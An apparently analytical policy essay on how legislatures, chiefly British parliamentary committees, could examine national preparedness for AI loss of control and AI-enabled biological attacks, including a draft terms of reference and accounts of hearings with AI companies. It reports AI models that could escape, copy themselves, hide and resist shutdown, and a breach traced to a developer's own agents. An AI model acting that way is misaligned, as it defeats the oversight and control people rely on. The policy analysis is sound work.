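Lord Arbuthnot's figure of 211,000 deaths from Covid-19 would score 8. A committee interested in extreme risks might set its threshold at 6 or 7. It should not set the threshold as high as the worldwide harm described in the US Act of 2022, because an attack that killed 100,000 people in one country might not qualify.

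A committee can also define severity by what the state can handle, so that an event qualifies if it would need more beds, staff or legal authority than normal arrangements supply. This definition is closer to what preparedness means than a numerical threshold is, but it is harder to apply. The committee would have to measure the state's capacity before it knew what was in scope, and measuring capacity is most of the inquiry.

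The threshold, wherever it is set, should apply to the event the committee is worried about, not to the incidents it studies. A committee that could study only incidents that killed more than 1,000 people would have to ignore the Hugging Face breach, which killed nobody, and nearly all other recent evidence about how AI developers behave when something goes wrong.

### How far ahead to look

In December 2025 Lord Murray of Blidworth, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, asked two American professors what AI would do over the next ten years and how certain they were. One of them, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, advised planning around several scenarios rather than trusting any single forecast. He said that in 2022 some of the world's best forecasters had put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent,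 while insiders had put it at 8 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both did so in 2025.

If a committee asks about the next ten years, it can examine work that takes that long, such as building vaccine factories, training specialists and negotiating treaties, but a minister can answer with an aspiration. If it asks about the next two years, the period officials use to score malicious risks, it can check the answers against budgets and staff lists. However, it may leave out AI systems that do not exist yet, the subject of most of the warnings.

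For longer-term risks, the terms of reference could avoid dates. Members would ask what the state could do today, and then whether the same arrangements would work against an AI model that could copy itself and hide. They would not need to agree on when such a model might arrive.

### Prevention and foreign countries

An inquiry that includes prevention has to consider licences, testing before release and bans. These questions are likely to take up most of the written evidence and hearings, because companies have a lot of money at stake in them and campaigners care intensely about them. The Commons business committee's inquiry into AI security ended with a list of gaps in the rules for developers. A committee that examines only the response can spend its time on staff, powers and stocks, and may find it easier to keep members of different parties in agreement.

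Some events allow no useful response, such as Gruetzemacher's cases in which nobody could regain control of an AI system. This is a drawback of leaving prevention out, and the committee could address it by examining prevention for those events only. Incident reporting would stay in scope under any version of the terms, because the government cannot respond to an incident it does not know about.

Whether to examine domestic or cross-border effects depends partly on whom the committee can question. It can call its own country's ministers and officials, and its parliament can act on its recommendations. It cannot summon an American official or, in practice, compel a company with no presence in the country to give evidence. A purely domestic inquiry is therefore quicker and more likely to produce usable recommendations. For Britain, though, it would omit the places where most frontier models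 are built and many of the servers they run on. A simple remedy is to ask British officials whom they would call in Washington or Beijing, and whether that person has agreed to take the call.

### Three British inquiries that met AI

In 2026 three British parliamentary committees published reports that dealt with AI, but each had set out to examine a subject that was narrower than catastrophe or different from it.

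The Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the finance ministry, began its inquiry in February 2025. According to Lewis Silkin's *Treasury Committee calls for evidence about use of AI in financial services* (2025), the committee's main questions covered how financial firms used AI and how that might change over ten years, whether AI could raise productivity, the risks to financial stability, the effects on consumers, and how regulators should balance these concerns. On stability, members asked about cyber security, dependence on a few technology companies, false outputs from AI, and herding, in which many firms' systems buy or sell the same things at once.

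The committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January. It had heard that herding could cause a financial crisis in the worst case, and that British firms relied heavily on a small number of US suppliers. It criticised the authorities' "wait and see" approach. According to The Independent's *UK financial system ‘may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents’*, the committee asked the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests based on an AI-driven market shock, and asked the government to bring critical AI and cloud suppliers under the regulators' supervision. The committee's chair, Dame Meg Hillier, said she did "not feel confident that our financial system is prepared" for a major AI incident.

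This inquiry came closest of the three to testing preparedness, because it named the institutions that should rehearse and the shock they should rehearse for. But its questions were about AI as a tool that firms use, not about a model acting outside anyone's control. They also covered only the financial system. A test of banks alone would not show whether people could buy food if payments and electricity failed in the same week.

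The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's inquiry was about how international science could support economic growth, British influence abroad and national security, according to the committee's *Science diplomacy* page. It did not set out to examine AI. Because the subject was so broad, members decided to concentrate on health and life sciences, quantum technology and space. Then the US government barred foreigners from using the most powerful models of the American developer Anthropic. The committee's chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, told the Commons on 9 July that this was a "watershed moment" and proof that a "kill switch" existed, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). She meant that another country could turn off Britain's access to a useful model, although people who work on AI safety generally use the phrase for a way to turn off a dangerous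 one.

The committee's report, *Science diplomacy* (2026), had come out two days earlier. According to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026), members warned in the report that British scientists could lose key technologies "at a whim". They wanted the government to define what it meant by technological sovereignty, especially for AI, and to identify where its supply chains depended on others. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government had resisted publishing a list of the technologies it wanted to control, citing national security. Onwurah replied in the Commons that China and Russia probably knew Britain's weaknesses quite well already, and that it was British companies that needed the information.

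Dependence on foreign models could matter a great deal in an emergency, for instance if defenders were using one to find flaws in water companies' software. Because of their remit, members asked how losing access would affect research and industry. They had no particular reason to ask how it would affect an emergency response, or about the opposite danger, that nobody could shut down a foreign model running on British servers. In September 2025 they heard from Dame Jenny Harries, former head of the UK Health Security Agency. If the inquiry had been about preparedness, they could have asked her what the country would lack in an outbreak of an engineered virus.

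The third inquiry, by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, went furthest towards extreme risk, although its remit was to explore what regulation might be needed to protect human rights as people develop and use AI. In February 2026 one of the committee's members, Baroness Chakrabarti, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, which regulators could block a system if they found serious risks before its release. Narayan cited legal conditions on automated decisions and said that in many other areas regulators checked compliance afterwards. Chakrabarti observed that medicines need approval in advance and AI does not, but Narayan thought AI was more like the internet than like a medicine.

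Most of the committee's September report covers familiar rights questions. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, had said that the privacy challenges were complex but not insurmountable under existing legislation, but the committee concluded that the law was inadequate. It called for an AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems and for a single independent regulator that could test systems, stop their release and order their withdrawal, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Developers of powerful models would have to submit them to AISI.

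According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the committee also discussed harms spreading beyond human control and cited the July incident at OpenAI. It recommended prohibiting the development of very powerful systems that might evade control, including superintelligence. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, named subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling or biometric data as possible subjects for a ban but did not mention superintelligence.

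The committee's main recommendations are about law and regulation. A regulator with the power to withdraw a model from sale would help before an emergency and perhaps at the start of one, but it would not trace copies of the model on servers abroad. The committee's remit did not cover which minister would lead the response or how hospitals would cope.

So the remits left room for severe dangers. Each committee came across them and then recommended a kind of remedy common in its own field: the committee that deals with banks recommended stress tests, the science policy committee a strategy, and the rights committee legislation. Their main recommendations did not settle who would run the national response. Three inquiries are not many, and timing also played a part, since the Treasury Committee reported six months before the breach at Hugging Face. But the pattern suggests that a legislature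 has to ask explicitly about emergency plans if it wants to know about them.

### Whether extinction belongs in scope

At the human rights committee's hearing in December 2025, the Conservative MP Sir Desmond Swayne said he had received a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He asked the witnesses to rate from one to ten how concerned they were about superintelligence as a threat to the right to life. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered eleven. Swayne asked whether people should stock up and build a bunker. "You cannot prepare," Yampolskiy replied. He thought the only chance was not to build superintelligence. He compared the gap between a superintelligent system and the cleverest people to the gap between humans and squirrels, and said this would make the system's actions impossible to anticipate.

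Mollick was more sceptical that anyone would develop superintelligence, and put himself at four or five. He said his five should not discourage legislators from listening to people who put themselves at eleven. He wanted legislators to deal with the changes already reaching schools and workplaces while also thinking about superintelligence, and admitted that doing both was very hard.

Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, gave legislators different advice in September 2026. His office was not recommending "an extinction threat plan", according to KSL, a Utah broadcaster. Boyd accepted that entities far more capable than humans could be dangerous, but said that AI was not yet capable enough to pose a real risk of extinction and that nobody knew what to do so far ahead. Ken Ivory, a Republican state representative who had been listening to podcasts on the subject,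 was surprised that Boyd was not more worried. Boyd suggested that lawmakers could require companies to report what their models can do, and could protect whistleblowers.

Yampolskiy and Boyd disagree about the danger, but neither wants an emergency plan for extinction. Yampolskiy thinks no such plan could work and would put the effort into preventing superintelligence, while Boyd thinks it is too early to write one and would monitor the technology instead. They disagree mainly about how much prevention is justified now, and a committee limited to emergency response could not consider that question.

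Boyd's point about capabilities was advice for the time being, and he said that progress was rapid. His other reason is less convincing. If nobody knows what to do, and the likely measures include treaties that take years to negotiate, that is a reason to ask early. He was also advising a state, whereas a national government has more to plan because it can negotiate with other countries and has its own intelligence agencies.

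Narayan's objection was about priorities. In February he told the human rights committee that the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, had been an "insular, elite conversation" about very long-term questions. He welcomed a shift towards harms that people were already experiencing, such as those to children online. His objection has some force, since an inquiry has a limited number of hearings and children are being harmed now. But by October he was himself announcing preparations for serious incidents involving autonomous AI.

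Alex Sobel, the MP behind the proposed ban on superintelligence, was chairing the human rights committee by the time it reported. The case for his bill in PoliticsHome is that a superintelligent system would resist shutdown and copy itself, endangering the country that built it as much as any other. Critics could fairly ask whether a chair with his own bill would keep an open mind, but campaigners are not the only people concerned about irreversible outcomes. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reports that in January 2026 a member of the House of Lords quoted a warning from AISI that the worst case could be a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control".

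A committee examining extinction could easily spend its hearings on whether it will happen. Two well-informed witnesses gave scores of eleven and five, and legislators could not settle by vote which was right. But if the terms of reference excluded the subject, members could not ask what would have to be in place before a loss of control became irreversible. The terms should probably let the committee examine extinction through that question, but not estimate probabilities.

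### An example of terms of reference

The draft below is an illustration, which no legislature has adopted. It is for a temporary committee of the British Parliament.

*Illustration: inquiry into preparedness for loss of control over AI and AI-enabled biological attack*

The committee will examine whether the United Kingdom could detect, contain and recover from two kinds of event: an AI system acting outside human direction when people cannot readily stop it, and the deliberate release of a pathogen made or altered with the help of AI. It will consider events that could kill more than 10,000 people in the United Kingdom, or leave five million without an essential service for a week. It may use smaller incidents and near misses as evidence.

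The committee will examine the country's readiness as of the day the inquiry opens, and then consider how the same arrangements would perform against more capable AI systems. It will consider prevention where no response could work. It will not examine the effects of AI on jobs, education or copyright. It will publish an interim report within four months and a final report within twelve. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy will then take over its papers and follow up its recommendations.

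| Question | Reason for asking |
|---|---|
| 1. Which scenarios does the government plan for, and how many people would die in the worst of them? | The guide to the 2026 register lists no loss-of-control scenario, and a top score hides the number of deaths. |
| 2. How would officials learn that a model had escaped or that an outbreak was deliberate, and how soon? | OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face breach to its own agents. |
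| 3. Who would be in charge during the first 24 hours, and who would take over if the emergency spread? | The minister's answer in March 2026 named no lead department for loss of control. |
| 4. What legal powers could ministers use to shut down servers or stop a sale of DNA, and what would they have to prove first? | Ministers have never used the Civil Contingencies Act this way, and a crisis is a bad time to discover what it allows. |
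| 5. What staff, laboratories, medicines and equipment would each scenario require, and how much is available? | Officials compare readiness with their existing worst-case scenarios, so they may never have measured what an escaped model would demand. |
| 6. What would the response need from foreign governments and companies, and what would happen if they refused? | The US government has already barred foreigners from using some of Anthropic's models. |
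| 7. At what point would containment become impossible, and what would have to be in place before then? | Members can examine the most extreme outcomes without agreeing on how likely they are. |
| 8. Which parts of these plans have ministers and officials rehearsed together, and what did they change afterwards? | Officials had run few exercises even for severe space weather. |

The figure of 10,000 deaths is ten times the lower limit of the register's top band. It is arbitrary, and 5,000 or 20,000 would work as well. Excluding jobs, education and copyright will annoy some witnesses, but those subjects could fill a year of hearings by themselves.

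The draft leaves out nuclear war, an AI-enabled attack on the power grid in which people kept control of the AI, and pathogens engineered without AI. The last omission matters least, because doctors would need much the same tests, beds and vaccines whether or not AI had helped design the pathogen. Omitting the grid attack is more serious, and a committee with more time could add it.

A committee with less time could start with questions 3 and 4. Neither requires a forecast, and officials who have done the planning should be able to answer both within a week.

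## Getting evidence from ministers, companies and secret assessments

A minister with no plan for an escaped AI model is unlikely to say so unprompted, and a company that finds a dangerous flaw may prefer to fix it quietly. A committee can ask both for evidence, but whether it can compel them to answer depends on who they are, which country they are in and whether the answer is secret.

### How an inquiry collects evidence

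After a British committee calls for evidence, anyone may reply in writing, usually within a few weeks. Clerks read the submissions, suggest witnesses and draft questions for members. An open call is an easy way to find people the committee has never heard of, such as a hospital engineer who knows how long the generators would actually run. But it favours organisations that pay staff to write submissions, such as companies and campaign groups, and the committee may never hear from the engineer.

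Hearings let members ask follow-up questions, and the order of witnesses matters because members who hear independent experts first can compare the ministers' answers with what the experts said. The Commons Business and Trade Committee used this order in its inquiry into AI at work, which it held before turning to AI security. The transcripts, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), show that members began on 14 April with two academics, Neil Lawrence and Dame Wendy Hall, and finished on 8 July with three ministers, by which time the committee had asked 237 questions.

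Committees hold most hearings in public. They can sit in private if a witness has commercial or security secrets to discuss or is afraid of an employer, and they can publish part of the transcript later.

Members can also ask questions by letter. During its inquiry into AI in finance, the Treasury Committee wrote to six technology firms to ask, among other things, how they had prepared for system failures, according to City AM's *UK Treasury questions OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta over AI in financial services*. The firms had until 1 October 2025 to reply, and the Treasury Committee (2025) published their answers on 9 October. Written answers are usually less candid than those given at a good hearing because lawyers have checked them, but they are easier to compare between companies.

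A committee can also ask for documents, make visits and hire specialist advisers, who are often academics paid by the day. An adviser can tell members when a technical answer has not addressed the question. But people who know frontier AI well have often worked for an AI company or received money from one, so committees ask advisers to declare their interests.

### Powers to compel

Commons committees normally invite witnesses. If someone refuses, the committee can issue a summons, but only the full House can punish a person who ignores it. The House last fined anyone in 1666 and last imprisoned anyone in 1880. In April 2019 it admonished Dominic Cummings, who had directed the campaign to leave the European Union, for refusing to give evidence to a committee. He became the Prime Minister's chief adviser less than four months later. In 2022 the Commons Privileges Committee proposed making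 such a refusal a criminal offence.

Committees have less formal power over ministers than over ordinary citizens. They cannot order a minister to attend or make a Secretary of State's department hand over papers. Ministers usually attend anyway, because it is the convention and their absence would embarrass them. Officials give evidence on behalf of ministers, who can decide which official to send and what that person may disclose.

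The full House of Commons can demand government papers. In November 2018 it demanded the legal advice on the agreement for leaving the European Union. Ministers refused, the House found them in contempt on 4 December, and they published the advice the next day. The same method could in theory force ministers to release an emergency plan, but it needs the support of a majority of MPs, and the 2018 government did not have a secure majority with which to block it.

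Congress has stronger sanctions. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, spent four months in prison in 2024 for defying a subpoena from a House committee. In 2016 the Senate sued the head of Backpage, a classified advertising site, and a judge ordered him to produce documents. These powers work less well against the executive branch. When the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt in 2012, the Justice Department, which he led, declined to prosecute him.

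| | House of Commons | US Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Formal demand | A committee issues a summons | A committee, or often its chair alone, issues a subpoena |
| If a private witness refuses | The House can find the person in contempt | The chamber can refer the case to prosecutors or seek a court order |
| Likely penalty | A public rebuke | A fine or up to a year in prison, if prosecutors act and a court convicts |
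| If the government refuses | The full House can demand papers, if enough MPs vote for it | The chamber can sue or withhold money; prosecution is unlikely |
| Companies abroad | A summons works only on people and papers in Britain | A subpoena can reach foreign companies that have a presence in the United States |

The threat of a subpoena can be enough to make companies attend a hearing. The New York City Council held one on AI risk on 5 October 2026. Meta agreed to come, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did so only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to its Speaker, Julie Menin, in Ya Libnan's *we are racing to build and grow our own adversary* (2026). Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena. Menin concluded that none of the four companies that did attend could quantify the risk of a cataclysm.

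### When the witness is a foreign company

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, repeatedly refused to appear before a Commons committee that was investigating disinformation. The committee could do little while he stayed out of Britain. That November it learned that the founder of an American software company that was suing Facebook was visiting London with internal Facebook documents. The chair sent the serjeant at arms, who enforces the House's orders, to the founder's hotel. The committee obtained the documents and published many of them, though this took some luck, because the founder could have left them in California.

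Most frontier AI companies are also American. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so a committee could summon their London staff. But those staff may not know how their company secures its test environments, and the committee could not compel the engineers in San Francisco who do know to give evidence.

Companies prefer to send government relations staff to give evidence. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of the team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, to New York, but eight days later it sent its European head of policy, Lord Booth-Smith, to the Commons. A Commons committee could not have compelled him to attend because he was a member of the House of Lords.

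American legislators often ask to hear from chief executives. In an August 2026 letter, Representative Greg Casar and colleagues urged the Speaker of the House to arrange open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A chief executive can make promises that bind the company and will draw media coverage, but an engineer is more likely to know how long it would take to shut down every copy of a model. An engineer is therefore usually the better witness for an inquiry into preparedness, and a committee can ask for one by stating in its invitation what the witness needs to know.

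Former employees can fill some of the gap. British courts cannot hold people liable for what they tell a committee, even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. That protection may do little for someone whose shares, job prospects and former employer are all in California. Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, two of whom had helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach. They said the company was punishing them for speaking out or working with outside researchers, and warned that colleagues would now be afraid to talk. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Whichever account is right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from helping a committee.

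### The business committee questions the AI companies

The business committee had trouble getting evidence from its own government before it approached the companies. In July 2026 it asked for a meeting with the AI Security Institute (AISI). On 7 September its Labour chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI had then offered a date during Parliament's recess for the party conferences. Byrne copied the letter to the AI minister and asked for a reply by 15 September.

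On 22 September the committee wrote to Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with ten questions. They covered compulsory safety tests, AISI's access to models and training data, and whether executives who approve a model's release should be personally liable for it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). Members also asked whether the firms would accept a duty to report serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour by AI systems and evidence of loss of control. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reports that the firms had a week to say whether they would attend the hearing and were to answer the questions in writing before it.

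All four sent someone on 13 October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the former employees' evidence to them immediately, which gave them much less time to prepare a reply than if the former employees had appeared a week earlier. AISI and the officials came last, so members could ask them about everything the committee had just heard.

The companies disagreed about binding rules. Booth-Smith said that voluntary commitments were not enough. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some duties to be compulsory, starting with incident reporting. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind was asked directly whether the company supported a binding legal framework, and said that its priority was to work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta pointed to Britain's existing sector regulators. According to Infobae, Byrne later told Wired that the session was meant to bring out these differences. That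 was a legitimate aim for a committee considering regulation, but it left less time to ask what each company would do in the first hour after an escape.

#### Who decides that a model is safe

The companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. As evidence, Duff Gordon said OpenAI had cancelled the release of its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. The company must have given something up by cancelling the release, which counts in its favour. But OpenAI itself had set the standard, run the tests and judged the result.

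The committee found that companies use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them, according to a summary by the Society for Computers and Law. One company might hold back a model that can help with half the steps in making a dangerous virus, while another might hold it back only if it can help with all of them. Both could truthfully tell MPs that they never release a model they consider unsafe.

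The former employees doubted that the industry's culture would correct this. They described commercial pressure, contractual restrictions and financial reasons for staff to keep quiet. People who have left a company over safety are likely to think badly of it, and their knowledge goes out of date. But the contractual restrictions are written down, so a committee can ask the company for the contracts instead of deciding whom to believe.

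#### What the companies could switch off

The most useful exchange for an emergency planner was about how the companies would respond if MI5, MI6, GCHQ or AISI warned that a model was dangerous. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would investigate at once and could stop training or deployment if it controlled the model. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency produced convincing evidence. Both added that their companies do not always control a model when another company offers it to customers, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*.

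A government plan that only involves telephoning the developer would therefore fail in some cases. Officials would also need a list of the cloud companies that host each model, and a night contact at each. They would need to agree beforehand on what evidence would be convincing, since Anthropic's promise depended on such evidence. Otherwise, an argument about proof could use up the hours in which containment was still possible.

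De Zoete told the committee that AISI could not stop a company from releasing a model, even one that AISI considered dangerous. AISI does not certify or approve models. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, agreed that the arrangement was voluntary for the moment. Their short answers to direct questions established more about the state's powers than the written answers ministers had given earlier in the year.

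### The November report

The committee agreed its report four weeks after the hearing and published it on 18 November. According to SCL, members want Britain to adopt AI more widely, and calculated from international estimates that this could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. They argue that people will not use AI they do not trust. The table lists the ten gaps they found in British safeguards. It also describes how each gap could matter in an emergency, which was not the report's main concern.

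| Gap | How it could matter in an emergency |
|---|---|
| No definitions of unacceptable harm or thresholds for risk | Officials have no agreed point at which to act |
| No legal right of access to models | AISI might have to study a model for the first time during the crisis |
| No independent check on safety claims | Planners have to trust the developer's account of what a model can do |
| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | A model can escape before its release, when few outsiders know it exists |
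| No compulsory safety assessment before high-risk systems are deployed | Responders may have no record of known weaknesses |
| No duty to report incidents and near misses | The government may hear of an escape late |
| No power to restrict or halt unsafe work | Ministers would have to persuade the company or try untested emergency powers |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Nobody can recall copies that users have already downloaded |
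| Unclear liability and redress | Victims may struggle to obtain compensation |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | The first people to see a problem may keep quiet |

The committee wants a new regulator to close several of these gaps. The regulator could require independent checks on safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a model's deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

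There are good reasons to separate the regulator from AISI. Companies may show AISI more if it cannot fine them or ban their products. Separation also makes it clear who is responsible if ministers ignore a technical warning. But the regulator would need its own experts to understand AISI's evidence, and they would be hard to recruit because the companies pay so well. It would also be one more body to consult in an emergency. A law creating the regulator would have to specify whether it or a minister could order a suspension at short notice.

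A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but it would struggle to stop a training run in Texas. The committee accepted that Britain also needs international agreements. It asked ministers to publish, within three months, their aims for the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies. It also said that international negotiations should not delay domestic safeguards.

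In August the AI minister defended voluntary testing without ruling out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The government normally replies to Commons committee reports within two months, so its formal reply to this one is due in mid-January 2027. The Prime Minister indicated some of the government's thinking earlier, when Byrne questioned him on 30 November.

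### The Prime Minister and the AISI letter

The Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees, is the only committee that regularly questions the Prime Minister. Its members can press a point for longer than anyone can at Prime Minister's Questions, but they have to cover the whole of government in an afternoon.

Byrne asked Andy Burnham how Britain would improve its defences against AI-enabled attacks and against AI systems that were advancing faster than people could make them safe. Burnham replied that he had received a letter from AISI the day before and would quote two of its key passages, according to the transcript Byrne posted that evening (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). One passage described companies using AI to build their next models, which could lead to AI that improves itself without human involvement. In the other, AISI warned, while stating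 its uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them.

The government published the letter the same afternoon. Besides the two passages, it contained other warnings that MPs could have asked about, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which summarised a Politico report. AISI told the Prime Minister that signs of AI improving itself might appear only after the process had begun, and that there was no reliable evidence that existing safety methods would work on much more powerful systems. If the warning signs may come too late, a plan that waits for them is inadequate, and somebody should have asked Burnham whether the government's plan did that. But members had no time to study the letter before questioning him. They could have used it if AISI had sent it to the committee that morning.

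According to LBC, Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The rise is alarming, but part of it could come from victims becoming better at recognising AI tools or more willing to report attacks. A committee could ask the centre how it decides whether an attack was AI-assisted, and whether it changed its method during the year.

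The new Cabinet committee on AI is meant both to take advantage of the technology and to manage it safely. Burnham will chair it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Having the prime minister as chair gives the committee the authority to decide which department would lead the response to a loss of control, a question ministers had avoided in March. But prime ministers have little spare time, and a committee that also promotes AI could spend most of its meetings on growth. Governments normally publish a Cabinet committee's membership but keep its papers secret. MPs can still ask how often the committee has met and whether it has named a lead department.

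Burnham called for international agreement that people should be able to step in when AI goes wrong, that developers should report incidents quickly, and that independent experts should check their work. Byrne said that the Prime Minister had taken up many of his committee's principles. Their proposals do overlap, but the committee wanted legal duties, while Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help. Downing Street's account of the session does not mention an AI safety bill. In it, the government promises to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under security rules and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That might help officials find servers running an escaped model, but it would not give them power over the developer.

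### Access to secret assessments

While the AI companies were giving evidence on 13 October, the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, gave his annual speech on threats. According to Infobae, he said the misuse of AI that concerned him most was its potential to transform biological weapons, although this had not yet happened. A business committee could quote his speech but was unlikely to see the intelligence behind it.

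The Intelligence and Security Committee has much better access than an ordinary committee, which depends on what a minister chooses to share. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the Prime Minister nominates its nine members from both Houses after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, and each House votes on its own members. The committee can require MI5, MI6 and GCHQ to provide information, and its members are bound by the Official Secrets Act.

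Ministers keep some control even over the Intelligence and Security Committee. A Secretary of State can withhold sensitive information from it, and the Prime Minister can remove material from its reports if publishing it would harm the agencies' work. The Prime Minister also influences when a report appears. The committee sent its report on Russia to Downing Street in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election and a long delay in appointing new members.

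The committee's remit also limits what it can examine. Outside the three agencies, it covers only the parts of government listed in an agreement with the Prime Minister, and it has complained that ministers moved security work to other departments without extending the list. AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, and health officials are responsible for preparing hospitals. Members would need to establish which of these bodies they could question. They could probably learn a good deal about a terrorist group's interest in engineered viruses, but another committee would have to examine the number of isolation beds.

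In the United States, the law requires the President to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed about intelligence activities, but the committees do not always learn how officials judge AI. In August 2026 Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate committee, and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration's standards for deciding whether a model threatened national security were opaque, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026).

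Ordinary committees can receive closed briefings, where members learn things that officials would not say in public. This helps them avoid foolish recommendations, but they cannot check what they hear with an outside expert, and a minister can later claim that Parliament knew about a weakness. A committee can reduce these problems by agreeing beforehand what it can publish. For example, it might say whether it had seen a written plan and whether the plan named someone to take charge, without describing the plan itself.

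### The argument over secrecy

Attackers read public documents, so a report that named the water company with the weakest software, or the laboratory supplier that did not screen its orders, would save them months of work. A description of how officials detect an escaped AI model could help someone avoid detection. It might even help the model itself do so, since developers train AI systems on text from the internet.

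Officials also need people to admit mistakes. A hospital that expects the press to report its failures may overstate its readiness. Secrecy has a further justification for AI, because AISI has access to models only when developers allow it. A company that feared publication of every test result could stop cooperating.

The people who decide what to keep secret are often those whose planning would look bad if it were published. In 2016 the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic and found that its plans would not cope with a severe one. It did not publish the findings until October 2020, months into the Covid-19 pandemic. Publishing them earlier would probably not have made a pandemic more dangerous, and MPs could have used them to ask about protective equipment and care homes.

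Governments also apply secrecy unevenly. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had been able to test the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Narayan replied that the government did not give a running commentary on models being tested. In September, after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was withholding a model, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told journalists that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to LBC. If the government could safely tell the press about one successful test, ministers should be able to give Parliament a list of the models that AISI has and has not tested.

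There is a strong argument for keeping secret the details an attacker could use, such as locations, software flaws and methods of detection, but a weak one for keeping secret the existence of a plan, the name of the lead department or the date of the last exercise. The AISI letter shows that a government can publish a serious weakness without explaining how to exploit it. The decision is harder when, for example, ministers have no legal power to shut down a data centre. Publishing that fact might encourage an attacker, but Parliament cannot create the power without discussing its absence. A committee could tell ministers about the gap privately and give them a few months to act before publishing it.

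### Depending on the companies and AISI

Legislators rely on AISI to check companies' claims, but AISI needs the companies to give it access. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons science committee reported in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and asked the next government to name the developers that had refused. The reported dispute with Anthropic two years later suggests the problem persisted.

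AISI is still an unusual advantage. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But a committee that used AISI as its only technical adviser would be relying on one part of the executive to assess another. AISI's scientists can say how well a model writes malicious software, but they are less free to say that ministers have ignored their advice.

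Companies supply many of the other experts. At a US House hearing on AI and cyber security, the four witnesses were a Google executive, the head of an industry body for frontier developers, the head of a security company and an analyst from a civil liberties group, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Industry witnesses know how attacks happen and often give excellent evidence, but they also have an interest in selling their products and avoiding regulation. The one independent witness at this hearing could not check everything the other three said.

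Parliamentary staff are usually too few to make up the difference. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) examined large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with three staff. A few more people with technical training could do useful work even without access to a model. They could ask every company for its safety thresholds in the same format and compare the answers. They could also check promises made at hearings against the company's contracts, or find academics who have no financial ties to the industry. Technology assessment offices can help with longer studies. But if a developer had let nobody outside the company test an unreleased model, any of them would need a legal right of access to tell MPs what it can do.

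Staff can also keep track of earlier answers. In November 2023 Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, asked Rob Sherman of Meta and Owen Larter, then at Microsoft, whether their companies could recall a model that turned out to be unsafe. One said that it depended on the technology and how people were using it, and the other did not answer, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee*. Both men returned to Parliament on 13 October 2026, with Larter now representing Google DeepMind. A clerk who had kept the 2023 transcript could have given MPs the original question and answers, along with follow-up questions about the three years since.

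## Two House of Lords inquiries into national preparedness

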